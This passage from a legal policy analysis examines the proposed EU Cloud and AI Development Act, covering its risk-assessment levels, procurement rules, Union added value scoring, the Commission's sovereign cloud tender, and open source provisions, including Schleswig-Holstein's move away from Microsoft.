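- **Foreign access:** the risk that a third country obtains the data in breach of EU law, and the effect on public order.
- **Disruption:** the risk that the service fails, and the effect on public order.

Article 29 contains no weights or cut-off points. The Commission would supply templates and a methodology, which must specify how governments use the highest level for their most critical activities. Defence is the only example given of such an activity. Recital 63 also provides for guidance on which categories of information belong at which level. Governments could apparently depart from the methodology as long as they reported doing so.

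Governments might have to finish their first assessments before the Commission has issued the methodology. The first assessments are due one year after CADA enters into force. CADA as a whole would apply only from that same date, and Article 48 sets no earlier date for the Commission's power to issue the methodology. Parliament and the Council could easily fix this.

More seriously, the Commission may be unable to correct a government that leaves an activity off its list. It could change only the level "identified for the public sector activity in a risk assessment", and an omitted activity has no such level. Read literally, this would let the Commission move a police database from level 2 to level 3 but not add a hospital the government had omitted. A committee of national representatives would also vote on each correction, so a qualified majority of governments could block it.

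### A town hall, a hospital and a police force

A municipality's document system holds permits, council papers, letters and decisions on benefits. Public administration is a NIS2 sector, but the directive lists only central and regional bodies and lets each country decide whether to include local ones, so it is unclear whether a town hall belongs to a listed sector. If it does, the government still has to decide whether the system contributes to public order. A week without building permits would inconvenience people but hardly threaten public order, so level 1 is the likely result. The result could change if the system also held the town's evacuation plans, or if the government assessed all its town halls together. Article 29 does not specify how finely governments should divide activities.

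Health is a NIS2 sector, so a public hospital's patient records pass the sector test. They would probably pass the public order test too. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, names health as one of the sectors where an assessment could lead to a higher level. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also gave hospitals as her first example when she explained the package, in a statement that Lawfare quotes.

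The choice between levels 2, 3 and 4 is open. Patient records are very sensitive, and an outage can force a hospital to postpone operations. Even so, one government could accept level 2 if it trusted the safeguards, while another required level 3 for the same kind of records. A private hospital would have no obligation. Under Article 31, private organisations in the most critical NIS2 sectors may carry out similar assessments, but these are voluntary unless the Commission later makes them compulsory.

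A suitable grade would not guarantee that the hospital could keep working. The legal scholar Andrii Paziuk argues that CADA treats public institutions mainly as buyers of qualified services and neglects their role as administrators that must remain able to perform their legal duties (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act*, 2026). The assessment would determine the grade of the hospital's cloud service, but Article 29 does not require anyone to check whether doctors could treat patients for two days without that service.

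The police database is the easiest case. Article 29 names law enforcement, and files on suspects and informants clearly concern public order, which rules out level 1. If the files include EU classified information, they probably need level 3 or 4, because recital 62 envisages secure hosting of such information at those levels. Otherwise a government could choose level 2, which would in principle allow an American-controlled provider, and the Commission would have to decide whether to overrule that choice. If a police force shares responsibility for a database with an EU agency, the two would have to consider a joint assessment.

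Article 30 complicates all these cases. The European Commission's staff say in the impact assessment that the levels apply to critical use cases, not to whole authorities. In their example of a fictitious public water company, payroll, billing and helpdesk are candidates for level 1, and only water monitoring, incident response and early warning systems need a higher level. But Article 30 obliges contracting authorities "whose activities have been identified" as important for public order to buy only services at level 2 or above. Under a literal reading, the water company would need level 2 for its payroll as well. The Commission probably did not intend this, but that reading would make level 2 the normal level in hospitals and many ministries.

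### The public order threshold

Zuzanna Warso and Irion object to the filter in the first step. In their view, it effectively prevents governments from assessing level 1 activities, about 70% of the total, under the criteria in paragraph 2.

Education is not among the NIS2 sectors, so a school's records would normally stay at level 1, even if they contained years of notes on children's learning difficulties and family circumstances.

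The wording allows a milder reading. Governments must consider the criteria "in carrying out their risk assessments", and drawing up the list is part of the assessment, so a conscientious government would apply the criteria to everything in the listed sectors before deciding what to leave off. This reading helps only to a limited extent, because foreign access and disruption count only through their effects on public order. The risk to people whose data a service handles is considered separately, but a high risk there would not be enough to put an activity on the list.

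Much therefore depends on how broadly governments interpret "public order", which Article 29 does not define. Under EU case law, a country that restricts free movement on grounds of public policy must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Recital 49 of CADA is looser and includes economic security risks among public order concerns. Warso and Irion want to remove the public order threshold or at least define it broadly. They would also allow higher levels for activities unrelated to public order.

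### Where the 70% comes from

The figure of 70% is an estimate by the Commission's staff of how public use cases would divide between the levels:

| Level | Share of use cases | Open to American-controlled providers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | Only with safeguards against foreign interference |
| 3 | 9% | Only if the Commission admits the United States |
| 4 | 1% | No |

The University of Amsterdam researchers cite the combined 10% of use cases at levels 3 and 4 as a sign of the law's modest reach. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission believes American hyperscalers generally already have offers that meet level 1. On these figures, they could keep serving 70% of use cases with little change, and up to 90% if they satisfied the auditors at level 2.

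To arrive at the split, the staff talked to three public authorities, which represented about 200 public bodies in the most critical NIS2 sectors. They then compared the result with SecNumCloud, the French certification scheme for trusted cloud services. The French authorities estimated that 10% of public use cases need even more protection than SecNumCloud offers, and the Commission equates these with levels 3 and 4. SecNumCloud was to cover between a fifth and a quarter of the other 90%, or 18% to 22.5% of all use cases. The staff used the middle of that range, about 20%, for level 2 and assigned the remaining 70% to level 1.

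One weakness of the French comparison is that SecNumCloud's ownership rules are closer to level 3 than to level 2. They limit non-European shareholders to 24% of a provider's capital each and 39% together, so an American-owned company cannot qualify. The staff acknowledge that the individual criteria differ, but argue that the same type of provider could qualify for both SecNumCloud and level 2. If SecNumCloud corresponds to level 3 instead, the French figures imply that around 30% of use cases need a provider free of foreign control, three times the Commission's estimate.

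The interviews may be biased in the other direction. All of the roughly 200 bodies work in highly critical sectors, so they probably run more critical systems than the average public body. The level 1 share across the public sector could therefore be higher than 70%. The 200 bodies are only about 3% of a rough estimate of 6,400. The staff started from 160,000 organisations under NIS2, took 20% as essential based on French data, and then assumed that 20% of those are public. The French arithmetic also cannot separate level 3 from level 4, so the 9% and 1% figures seem to come from the interviews alone.

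In the second part of the impact assessment, the European Commission's staff say they added a sentence on representativeness after the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such studies, asked about it. They still call the split an assumption, and "about 70%" should be treated as one. The figure counts use cases rather than money or data, so a timesheet application and a national patient database could each count as one.

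How services are split between the levels would depend partly on what providers offer. The staff expect governments to consider the state of the market, so that they do not require services that do not exist yet. This is reasonable for a hospital that needs a working system next month. But a shortage of European services could keep the required levels low, which would give European providers little reason to invest in better services.

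### World trade rules

World trade law provides a serious argument for keeping the threshold. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, the EU, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and others open many public contracts to each other's companies. The agreement prohibits a party from treating a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. Levels 3 and 4 would do that, so the EU needs an exception.

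In recital 64, the Commission relies on Article III:2(a) of the agreement, which permits measures necessary to protect public morals, order or safety. It would be easy to argue that police files need a provider free of American control, but much harder to argue this for parking permits. A longer list of activities could also endanger the rest of the scheme, because the exception does not cover disguised restrictions on trade. The Commission wants European providers to double their market share to 30% by 2035, and a complainant would certainly quote that target. A shorter list would make the claim that it protects public order more credible.

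This does not justify the whole threshold, though, because an assessment by itself does not restrict trade. Governments could apply the criteria to every public activity, including schools, and then decide what the results justify. That would address the part of Warso and Irion's objection about unassessed activities.

Level 2 is also easier to defend than levels 3 and 4 because it does not exclude foreign-controlled providers. It does burden them more than European ones, so the EU would still need a justification. The Commission already wants level 1, which requires a seat in the EU, for activities that no government considers relevant to public order. If it can defend that requirement for every town hall, it should be able to defend somewhat stricter rules for particularly sensitive records.

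The agreement also has separate exceptions for national security and for the protection of human life and health. The health exception fits a hospital better than the public order exception does. The agreement applies only to contracts above certain values, and only to the public bodies and services that each party has listed. Some municipal purchases may fall outside it, though bilateral trade agreements could still apply. Companies from countries that have not joined, such as China, have no rights under it.

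The trade argument is therefore strong against Warso and Irion's proposal to allow the highest levels without a link to public order, but weak against a broader assessment and a wider use of level 2. A WTO panel's ruling is hard to predict because "public order" could cover more or less than the Commission hopes. A footnote in the WTO's agreement on services limits a similar exception to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to fundamental interests of society. The political risk may be greater than the legal one, because Lawfare considers CADA the most important part of the package for transatlantic relations.

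### Market power and lock-in

Warso and Irion also criticise the assessment method, because the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but would treat it as an information security risk. Information security assessments involve estimating the damage if outsiders read a system's data or interrupted the system, then choosing protection to match.

This works well for a police database and less well for the municipality's document system. The municipality's data may not be sensitive and a short outage may be tolerable, so the security risk is low. The system's level would not rise even if the municipality had used one company's office software for fifteen years, could not move its archive at a reasonable cost, and had to accept whatever price the company set at the next renewal.

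The Commission lists lock-in, economic coercion and monopoly pricing among the risks of dependence in recital 50, but the criteria in Article 29 mention none of them. The impact assessment linked the risk of disruption to reliance on one or a few foreign providers, whereas Article 29 refers only to "possible service disruption".

The omission matters because small risks can add up. The damage is limited if one town loses its document system for a week, but if thousands of towns lose theirs on the same day because they share a supplier, public order could well suffer. A government that assessed each activity separately would miss this combined risk.

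Before the Commission published its proposal, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argued in *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act* that the real obstacle to Europe's digital resilience is the power and anticompetitive behaviour of the American companies, not red tape or a lack of investment. The institute's European arm has since examined the whole package in *Exit Strategy*, where Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka find many promising elements but want stronger guarantees that the package will not benefit the dominant foreign companies.

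A security assessment is simpler than a judgement about whether a supplier has become too powerful, and probably easier to defend in court. Other laws also deal with market power, at least in part. The EU's Data Act makes it easier to switch cloud providers, but the Commission writes that it "does not build the road" to a more sovereign cloud sector. Under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains very powerful platforms, the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services in November 2025, but it had not yet designated any cloud provider when it proposed CADA.

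CADA could take some account of market power without a change to Article 29. The criteria are a minimum, so the Commission could add lock-in and concentration to its methodology. Governments must also consider whether to use several vendors, although using two American vendors would not protect them from American law. An activity would still have to pass the public order threshold before any of these considerations could raise its level.

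### Twenty-seven national assessments

The technology industry group CCIA Europe has the opposite worry. It calls CADA a recipe for "fragmented discrimination across Europe in 27 different ways" that gives national capitals "carte blanche". It also fears that the rules could spread to thousands of private companies, such as banks and energy suppliers.

The complaint about fragmentation is partly justified. According to Agence Europe, the criteria for the grades would be the same throughout the EU, but member states would remain responsible for the assessments. A provider with a level 2 grade might be able to sell to hospitals in one country but not in another. In *Beyond the headlines* (2026), the consultancy FleishmanHillard also expects differences between countries, because some governments are more willing and better prepared than others. It predicts forum shopping too, but a provider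 could not escape a strict assessment by moving its headquarters, since the required level depends on the buyer's country.

Still, different national schemes already fragment the market, and common grades would remove part of the problem. "Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, because governments would have to report their results and the Commission could lower a level as well as raise it. CCIA is right that the rules could reach private companies. Under Article 31, the Commission could require assessments and protective measures from companies in highly critical sectors without proposing a new law, although Parliament or the Council could object. But it would set these requirements through an EU-wide act, so they would not differ between the 27 member states.

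CCIA expects governments to set the levels too high, while Warso and Irion think most activities will stay too low. Some governments, probably including the French one, would use their discretion to require higher levels. Many others would have good reasons to choose lower ones, since a higher level could force a public body to pay for a migration and finish it within 12 months, while a low level costs nothing immediately. The Commission's staff also seem to expect limited change. In the scenario they consider more plausible, CADA would cause public bodies to move only the applications at level 4 and about half of those at level 3, or about 6% of the total. The staff spread these moves over three years, although Article 29 would allow only one.

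## Writing and scoring a public cloud tender

Once a government has decided which level an activity needs, the public body that runs the activity (the "contracting authority" in procurement law) has to buy a suitable service. Article 30 of CADA would determine which services it may buy, and Article 32 would give some bids extra points for contributing to Europe's technology industry. The University of Amsterdam researchers' most serious claim is that CADA could stop a public body from deliberately choosing a European provider at this stage.

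### The required level and the exceptions

Article 30 of the European Commission's proposal requires level 1 for activities outside the government's public order list and level 2, 3 or 4 for those on it. The law firm Eubelius notes that these duties apply whatever the contract is worth, whereas the EU's general procurement directive covers a municipality's service contracts only from a little over €200,000. Under CADA, a village that paid €300 a year for an online survey tool would need one graded at level 1 or higher. A small European supplier could declare level 1 for itself, provided it knew about the law. Publicly owned companies in the utilities sector would be exempt, which might include the water company in the Commission staff's example.

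The drafting of Article 30 leaves several gaps:

- **Exclusive use:** the article covers only services that authorities buy "for their exclusive use". This probably means that they buy for themselves and not for others. If it meant a cloud that no other customer shares, most ordinary cloud services would escape the rules.
- **Existing contracts:** authorities at level 1 must "use" graded services, while those at higher levels must "procure" them. A town hall in the middle of a five-year contract for an ungraded service could therefore be in breach as soon as CADA applied.
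- **The assigned level:** Article 30 does not tie an authority to the level that the government chose. A police force whose database needed level 4 would comply with the wording by buying level 2.

The Commission clearly did not intend the last result. Under recital 64, authorities on the list should buy "only the cloud computing service providing the appropriate level of assurance". Andrii Paziuk's abstract on the Legal Theory Blog also describes them as bound to the level the risk assessment indicates. But a recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks, so Parliament and the Council would need to correct the article.

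An authority could depart from the required level in exceptional, justified cases, on one of three grounds:

1. No service in the central register can do the job, no reasonable alternative exists, and the authority has not caused the problem by defining its needs too narrowly.
2. The authority ran a similar tender within the previous year and received no suitable bids.
3. Compliance would force it to buy at disproportionate cost.

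The cost exception is the most open to dispute. Eubelius notes that CADA does not define "disproportionate", whereas the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which also contains European preferences, presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. The firm expects competitors to challenge authorities that use the exception. It is also unclear whether the cost of switching providers counts. If it does, the authorities most locked in to a hyperscaler would most easily obtain an exemption.

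The exceptions also go further than they need to. An authority that qualifies for one may ignore the grades, so a hospital that found no level 3 service could buy an ungraded one without first looking for level 2. A court might object, since the authority has to justify its decision, but requiring the highest level available would be simpler.

### A ceiling or a floor

Warso and Irion argue that CADA risks setting a maximum for sovereignty requirements instead of a minimum. Suppose a municipality wants to replace its American office software. The government has not listed the activity, so level 1 applies, but the municipality limits its tender to level 3 services. This would currently shut out American-controlled providers.

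The municipality could surely accept a level 3 service that won an open tender, since it would also meet the level 1 criteria. The dispute is over whether the municipality may exclude bidders that don't meet the level 3 criteria.

The first argument for treating level 1 as a ceiling is the wording. Authorities outside the public order list must use services "recognised under Article 17 as having a Union assurance level 1", and the article does not say "at least level 1". The explanatory memorandum adds that the Commission chose a regulation to "fully harmonise" the rules for cloud services, which would achieve little if thousands of authorities could each add their own conditions. Recital 52 relies on the risk assessment to keep the use of the highest levels proportionate, and an authority that demanded level 3 without one would bypass that safeguard.

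Annex II in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives this reading some further support, because the drafters usually wrote down the choices they wanted to leave to the buyer. At level 2, a public body may ask for extra staff screening and EU citizenship. At level 1, the only express choices loosen the rules by letting the public body have its data or the provider's infrastructure outside the EU.

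Other passages, however, suggest that level 1 is a minimum rather than a maximum. In the same memorandum, the European Commission writes that authorities must buy level 1 "as a minimum requirement". Recital 64 calls level 1 "a minimum assurance level" and "a consistent baseline of safeguards". Recital 66 mentions requirements to adopt particular levels that are "imposed by or on public authorities", which suggests that authorities may impose some themselves. Eubelius, whose lawyers advise on procurement, also reads level 1 as a minimum.

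The floor reading is stronger because Article 30 contains no ban on asking for more, and the Commission's own explanation of the article uses the word "minimum". One of CADA's stated aims is also to reduce dependence on critical technologies, so it would be strange to infer a ban that protects this dependence. On the floor reading, CADA itself would not forbid the municipality's tender, but the municipality would still have to defend it under general procurement law, and CADA could make this harder.

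### What an authority may demand today

The EU's general procurement law, Directive 2014/24/EU, lets authorities decide what to buy. Their requirements must relate to the contract, be proportionate and treat bidders equally, and authorities may not design a tender to narrow competition artificially. Within these limits, a municipality can already require storage in the EU, encryption keys that only it holds, export of its data in open formats, and a right to end the contract if the provider changes ownership.

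A municipality cannot simply require a European-owned provider. EU law gives a company with its seat in the EU broadly the same rights whoever owns it, and the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement also protects many foreign bidders. A requirement based on the risk is more likely to be lawful, for example that no foreign authority can order the provider to hand over data or suspend the service. This might still exclude American-controlled companies, but the municipality would have to show that its data or its need for continuity justified the requirement.

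CADA would relieve authorities of much of this burden at the higher levels. A hospital assigned to level 3 could exclude American-controlled providers because the law required it to, without having to develop its own justification. The words "2, 3 or 4" in Article 30 would probably also let an authority that the government had assigned to level 2 require a higher level.

If the risk assessment assigned level 1 but the municipality demanded level 3, a hyperscaler's subsidiary could complain and point out that the government had not considered the activity relevant to public order. The municipality could reply that it had other good reasons, such as its dependence on one supplier. It might win, but many procurement officers would rather ask for level 1 than face a lawsuit.

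Irion's warning that CADA "could even prevent" a deliberate European choice is therefore justified as a risk, though the text does not clearly prevent such a choice. Adding the words "at least" to Article 30, and a sentence confirming that authorities may set stricter requirements under general procurement law, would remove most of the doubt. The trade rules would still limit what authorities could demand.

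### Points for Union added value

An authority can also favour European technology without excluding anyone, by giving points for it when it compares bids. Article 32 would make this compulsory in tenders for "innovative" cloud services and AI systems. The authority would have to assess four things:

- how far the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, including by using software or hardware designed or made in the EU;
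- whether it has integrated technology developed in the EU, such as results of EU-funded research;
- whether the innovation needed for the service improves security of supply and helps develop a European cloud and AI ecosystem;
- whether the service runs on hardware designed or made in the EU, as far as the market allows.

CADA does not define "innovative". The general procurement directive describes innovation as a new or significantly improved product, service or process, which would exclude many routine purchases. Under that description, a ministry renewing its e-mail contract would probably not have to award any points for Union added value. Recital 67 omits the word "innovative", so the Commission may have intended a broader duty.

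None of the four criteria depends on who owns the bidder. A hyperscaler that develops software in Munich and uses European research could earn some of the points. The hardware criterion also lets a bidder fall back on components from a third country that contributes to Europe's security of supply, and an American chip might qualify. European providers would probably score higher on average, but a European reseller of American services might not.

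Recital 67 suggests that authorities could give Union added value a maximum of 15 points out of 120. This is one eighth of the total, which sounds modest. An invented tender shows how much it could be worth. The authority gives 40 points for price, 65 for quality and 15 for Union added value, and calculates the price score as follows:

price score = (lowest price ÷ bid price) × 40

A hyperscaler bids €1 million and a European provider bids €1.5 million. They score equally on quality. The hyperscaler gets all 40 points for price, and the European provider gets 26.7. If the European provider also receives 15 points for Union added value and the hyperscaler receives none, the European provider wins 41.7 to 40. The two would tie if the European provider bid €1.6 million.

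In general, with P points for price and a lead of L points on Union added value, a bidder can charge up to L ÷ (P − L) more than the cheapest rival without falling behind:

| Lead on Union added value | Price premium it offsets, with 40 points for price | Price premium it offsets, with 60 points for price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 14% | 9% |
| 10 points | 33% | 20% |
| 15 points | 60% | 33% |

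A lead of 15 points is an extreme case. If the hyperscaler earned 5 points and the European provider 12, the lead of 7 would offset a price premium of about 21% when price carries 40 points. Hyperscalers offer many more services than their European rivals, so an authority that values breadth might cancel that lead by giving the hyperscaler 7 more points for quality. The European provider would then have to match the hyperscaler's price.

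The criterion can still decide who wins, although Article 32 requires it to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract" and recital 67 repeats that it should not be decisive. Eubelius points out that even 15 points can settle an award, because an authority cannot know in advance how far apart the bids will be on price and quality.

Taken literally, the requirement makes little sense, because any criterion that carries points can decide a close contest. The Commission presumably means that Union added value must weigh less than price and quality, but a losing hyperscaler could recalculate the scores without the 15 points and show that it would have won. By then the authority could not change its criteria. A binding maximum weight for Union added value in Article 32 would be clearer than a ban on decisive criteria, and authorities could use the points with less fear of a challenge.

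Article 33 would also require Member States to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. This is an objective with yearly reporting, not a quota for individual tenders. Recital 68 describes a narrower target, 25% of the relevant innovation procedures. The companies would not have to sell European technology, so a small firm that resells an American cloud could count towards the target.

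### Buying from several providers

An authority could also reduce its dependence by buying from several suppliers. Under a multi-vendor strategy, it might use one supplier for e-mail and another for its tax system. Under a more demanding form of multi-cloud strategy, it might keep several clouds in use and prepare its applications to move between them.

Article 29 would require governments and EU institutions to consider in their risk assessments whether either strategy is appropriate. Recital 65 places the same duty in "public procurement procedures", which suggests that the Commission wants buyers to consider both strategies for each tender. The difference matters for level 1 because a government that left an activity off its public order list might never consider several suppliers for it, and the authority would have no duty of its own under Article 30.

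Warso and Irion want public authorities to use several suppliers by default, so that an authority relying on one company would have to justify its choice. This would address lock-in directly, since an authority with a working second supplier can credibly threaten to leave the first. If authorities only had to consider using several suppliers, they could easily comply by adding a written explanation to the file.

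A two-cloud default would be expensive for small authorities, though. A town with three IT staff would need people who knew both systems, and would have to connect and secure them. It might also lose volume discounts. A second contract doesn't help much in an emergency if nobody has tested whether an application can run on the second cloud.

The default would therefore suit ministries, large hospitals and joint purchasing bodies better than small towns. A town could still benefit by buying through a joint contract with several suppliers, using one at a time and requiring open formats. The exception for small authorities would need a clear limit, or large authorities would also claim it on the grounds that having two suppliers is inconvenient.

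### The Commission's own sovereign cloud tender

The European Commission has already run the kind of tender that a determined national authority might want. According to the Commission's *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (2025), the tender opened in October 2025 and was worth €180 million over six years. It let EU institutions buy sovereign cloud services from up to four providers.

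Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), the evaluators judged sovereignty against eight objectives, which they used in two ways.

First, each bidder had to reach at least SEAL-2 (Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level 2) on every objective. The SEAL grades, which are separate from CADA's four levels, run from SEAL-0, for services entirely under foreign control, to SEAL-4, for services with no critical dependence outside the EU. At SEAL-2, EU law applies and can be enforced, but important foreign dependencies remain.

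Second, bidders that passed received a sovereignty score out of 100, which counted towards their quality score:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic ties to the EU, including ownership | 15% |
| Independent operation | 15% |
| Open and independent technology | 15% |
| Exposure to foreign law | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

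For each objective, the evaluators divided the bidder's points by the maximum and multiplied the result by the weight. A bidder with half the available points on supply chain would get 10 of that objective's 20 percentage points.

PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* reports that the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand called the framework "beyond parody" because independence from foreign governments counts for only 10% of the score. At that weight, a bidder with no points for legal independence and full marks elsewhere would score 90, the same as a bidder with half marks on supply chain and full marks elsewhere.

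But the criticism leaves out the minimum grade. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* states that the grade takes precedence and that the score only compares bids that have reached it. A bidder with no legal independence should fail before anyone calculates its score. The criticism is fairer for bidders that pass. SEAL-2 still allows some exposure to foreign export controls, and a bidder that removed all of this exposure would gain at most 10 percentage points.

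The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) announced four winners in April 2026:

| Winner | Partners or technology | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud and CleverCloud, both French | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | Its own technology; part of the Schwarz Group | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | Its own technology; part of the Iliad Group | SEAL-3 |
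| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, which uses Google's cloud technology, with Clarence and Mistral | SEAL-2 |

The result is good evidence that European providers can meet demanding technical requirements. The Commission judged all four to be of high technical quality, with strong security certification. The tender also shows that a buyer can make sovereignty a condition of entry before CADA exists. A Dutch municipality may not be able to copy every requirement, because EU institutions buy under their own financial rules, but the principles of equal treatment and proportionality are similar.

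The tender is weaker evidence about the whole market. It is worth €30 million a year on average, about 0.05% of the €61 billion European cloud market in 2024. The announcement does not list the losing bidders, so it is unclear whether European companies beat the hyperscalers or the hyperscalers did not bid.

The award to Proximus shows that two of the Commission's scales can rate the same technology differently. European companies operate the service, but the bid received SEAL-2, the lowest passing grade. Under the Commission's description of that grade, a provider cut off from the underlying technology could keep running but would not receive updates or security patches. Under CADA, the same kind of licensing arrangement might reach level 3 of 4.

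The European Commission also describes the SEAL-3 winners as immune to foreign supply chain disruption, which is an overstatement. It acknowledges in its guidance that SEAL-4 is currently unattainable because Europe depends on foreign suppliers for chips and other hardware, which the SEAL-3 winners need to expand.

According to the guidance, bidders had to answer 43 questions, 19 of them for every technical layer of their service, though the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) refers to 48 criteria. Bidders largely assessed themselves, and checking their claims took the evaluators a lot of effort. A small town could not easily repeat that work. CADA's common grades would be an improvement, because a town could look up a service in the register instead of investigating its owners and software.

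CADA would limit the buyer's freedom in return. In its own tender, the Commission chose the minimum grade and how much weight to give sovereignty. Under CADA, the government would set a national authority's level, and the authority could be unsure whether it was allowed to require a higher one. If Article 30 does cap the level a buyer can require, the cap would also bind EU institutions, so the Commission could have difficulty repeating its own tender for ordinary office systems.

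### Dutch plans to depend less on American clouds

According to the University of Amsterdam, Irion fears that CADA could undermine Dutch ambitions for greater digital sovereignty just as the country is taking steps towards it. In 2022, the government allowed ministries to use commercial public clouds under certain conditions, but Parliament has since called for less reliance on American clouds.

The planned American takeover of Solvinity, the Dutch company that helps run the country's national login system, shows why the details of a tender matter. To guard against such a sale, an authority needs either a contract it can end after a takeover or a legal requirement that the supplier remain under European control.

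CADA could help with the login system itself. The system serves central government and millions of citizens, so the Dutch government would have good reason to put it on the public order list. Because of the takeover, the service would probably lose a level 3 grade, but it might keep a level 2 grade if the company had sufficient safeguards.

A municipality's document system at level 1 would have much less protection. If an American company bought the provider, the service could stay at level 1, and CADA would give the municipality no reason to end the contract. The municipality could write a right to leave after a change of ownership into the contract, as it can today, but a provider might argue that this went beyond level 1.

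Dutch legislation could face a further obstacle. CADA's cloud rules are based on Article 114. Once the EU has harmonised a subject under that article, a country may ask to keep its existing stricter rules for reasons such as public security. To introduce new ones, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, so this exception does not help with cloud policy. France, which already has rules for sensitive data, would therefore be in a better position than the Netherlands, which is still developing its approach.

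This obstacle would arise only where CADA left no room for stricter national rules, so it depends on the same dispute over whether CADA's requirements are a maximum or a minimum. Under the EU treaties, each country also remains responsible for its national security, but this would be hard to extend to municipal office software.

The Dutch government would have considerable influence through its risk assessment. It could interpret public order broadly, list more activities and assign level 3 to those where it wanted European control. Unless the Commission overruled these choices, CADA might advance Dutch policy for listed activities. Irion's concern is much stronger for the many ordinary services that would stay at level 1. A Dutch town that wanted a European supplier for one of these would have to rely on an unclear article and be willing to go to court.

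## Using open source and sharing public clouds

An authority could also reduce its dependence without excluding any bidder by choosing open source software or by using another public body's cloud. CADA would promote both. The University of Amsterdam researchers find the support for open source limited and largely optional, and question how public bodies could share a cloud whose infrastructure they rent.

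### Open source and dependence on a supplier

Open source software comes with a licence that lets anyone inspect, use, change and redistribute the code. A customer of proprietary software needs the owner's permission to keep using it, so VMware's customers had few good options when Broadcom raised prices. If the supplier of an open source program raised prices, the customer could keep the program and hire another company to maintain it. Such a company would have to exist, though, and few small authorities could maintain a large cloud program themselves.

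An open source licence gives the customer no control over the machines that run the software. The open source databases Amazon offers as online services are as exposed to American law as its proprietary ones. Open source helps mainly by making it easier to leave a provider, because another can run the same software.

Dirk Schrödter, the digitalisation minister of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, warns in a presentation that moving into a software maker's own cloud deepens dependence. He also argues that buying European is no solution if it only replaces a foreign proprietary dependence with a European one, though that would at least reduce exposure to orders from foreign authorities. He concludes that only open source solves the problem, which goes too far, since somebody still has to run the software.

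For example, 1,000 employees began testing the state's AI assistant in April 2026, according to The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*. The assistant uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot withdraw the state's copy. The model first ran at IONOS, a German cloud company, and was due to move that summer to Dataport, a public IT provider that several German states own. The model would stay the same, but Dataport instead of IONOS would be able to read the data or stop the service.

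### The duties in Articles 41 to 44

CADA's chapter on open source has four articles, and most of the binding duties in it fall on the Commission:

| Article | Binding | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| **41: Encouragement** | The EU and Member States must take measures to encourage public bodies to use open source in their cloud and AI systems | Whether a public body uses it |
| **42: Reuse** | A public body that releases its own software as open source must use a repository connected to the EU catalogue | Whether it releases any software |
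| **43: Catalogue** | The Commission must maintain a free catalogue and decide on requests to connect other repositories | Whether a public body asks to connect its repository |
| **44: Network** | The Commission must set up a network of open source programme offices, which help public bodies use and publish such software, and convene it at least twice a year | Whether a public body has such an office, joins the network or follows its guidance |

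The researchers' description is therefore accurate. An authority that bought a proprietary system without considering any alternative would not breach Article 41. Article 42 creates a small extra task only for authorities that publish their code.

The French open source industry association CNLL reads the articles the same way. Its *European open source strategy* (2026) adds that the catalogue already exists, and that Article 42 leaves out software whose rights stay with a contractor, even if public money paid for it. CNLL welcomes the network, but the French government dismantled its own open source office in early 2024, and Article 44 would not require France to set up another.

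According to CNLL, a draft from late May 2026 still presented the release of publicly funded software as an obligation. Under recital 84 of the European Commission's proposal, the network should help implement "obligations to conduct an open-source assessment and to make software available for reuse". Articles 41 to 44 contain neither obligation, so the recital is probably left over from an earlier version.

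CADA imposes one firmer duty elsewhere. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) points out that every Member State's national cloud and AI strategy must include measures to support cloud systems built on open hardware and software. Governments would have to plan this support, but their public bodies could still buy other systems.

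France's 2016 law on the digital republic uses the same verb as Article 41, so it offers some evidence of how much encouragement achieves. CNLL considers the law a failure. It cites the Health Data Hub, a national health data platform that France hosted on Microsoft's cloud, and the education ministry's large contracts with foreign software companies. These cases show that encouragement did not stop such purchases, but it may still have had some effect, since nobody knows what French authorities would have bought without the law. The Health Data Hub is also a poor test of an open source rule, because the platform could have used only open source programs and still run on Microsoft's machines.

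### Schleswig-Holstein's move away from Microsoft

Schleswig-Holstein has gone much further than Article 41 would require. Its parliament decided in 2020 to use open source software, and in April 2024 its cabinet made LibreOffice the standard office package for about 30,000 employees. The state is replacing its software one component at a time:

| Task | Previous product | Replacement | Progress |
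|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | Microsoft Office | LibreOffice | Almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration by December 2025 |
| E-mail and calendars | Exchange and Outlook | Open-Xchange and Thunderbird | Completed in October 2025 after six months |
| Shared files | SharePoint | Nextcloud | Under way, with over 12,000 users |
| Operating system | Windows | Linux | State Chancellery largely switched by September 2026 |
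| User accounts | Active Directory | An open source directory service | Part of the plan since 2024 |

The switch to Linux is far behind the switch to open-source office software and e-mail. Schrödter (2026) announced in August that the State Chancellery, the head of government's office, had begun replacing its Windows computers with Linux ones. Heise online (2026) reported that over 200 Chancellery employees had switched by late September. That is less than 1% of the state's workforce.

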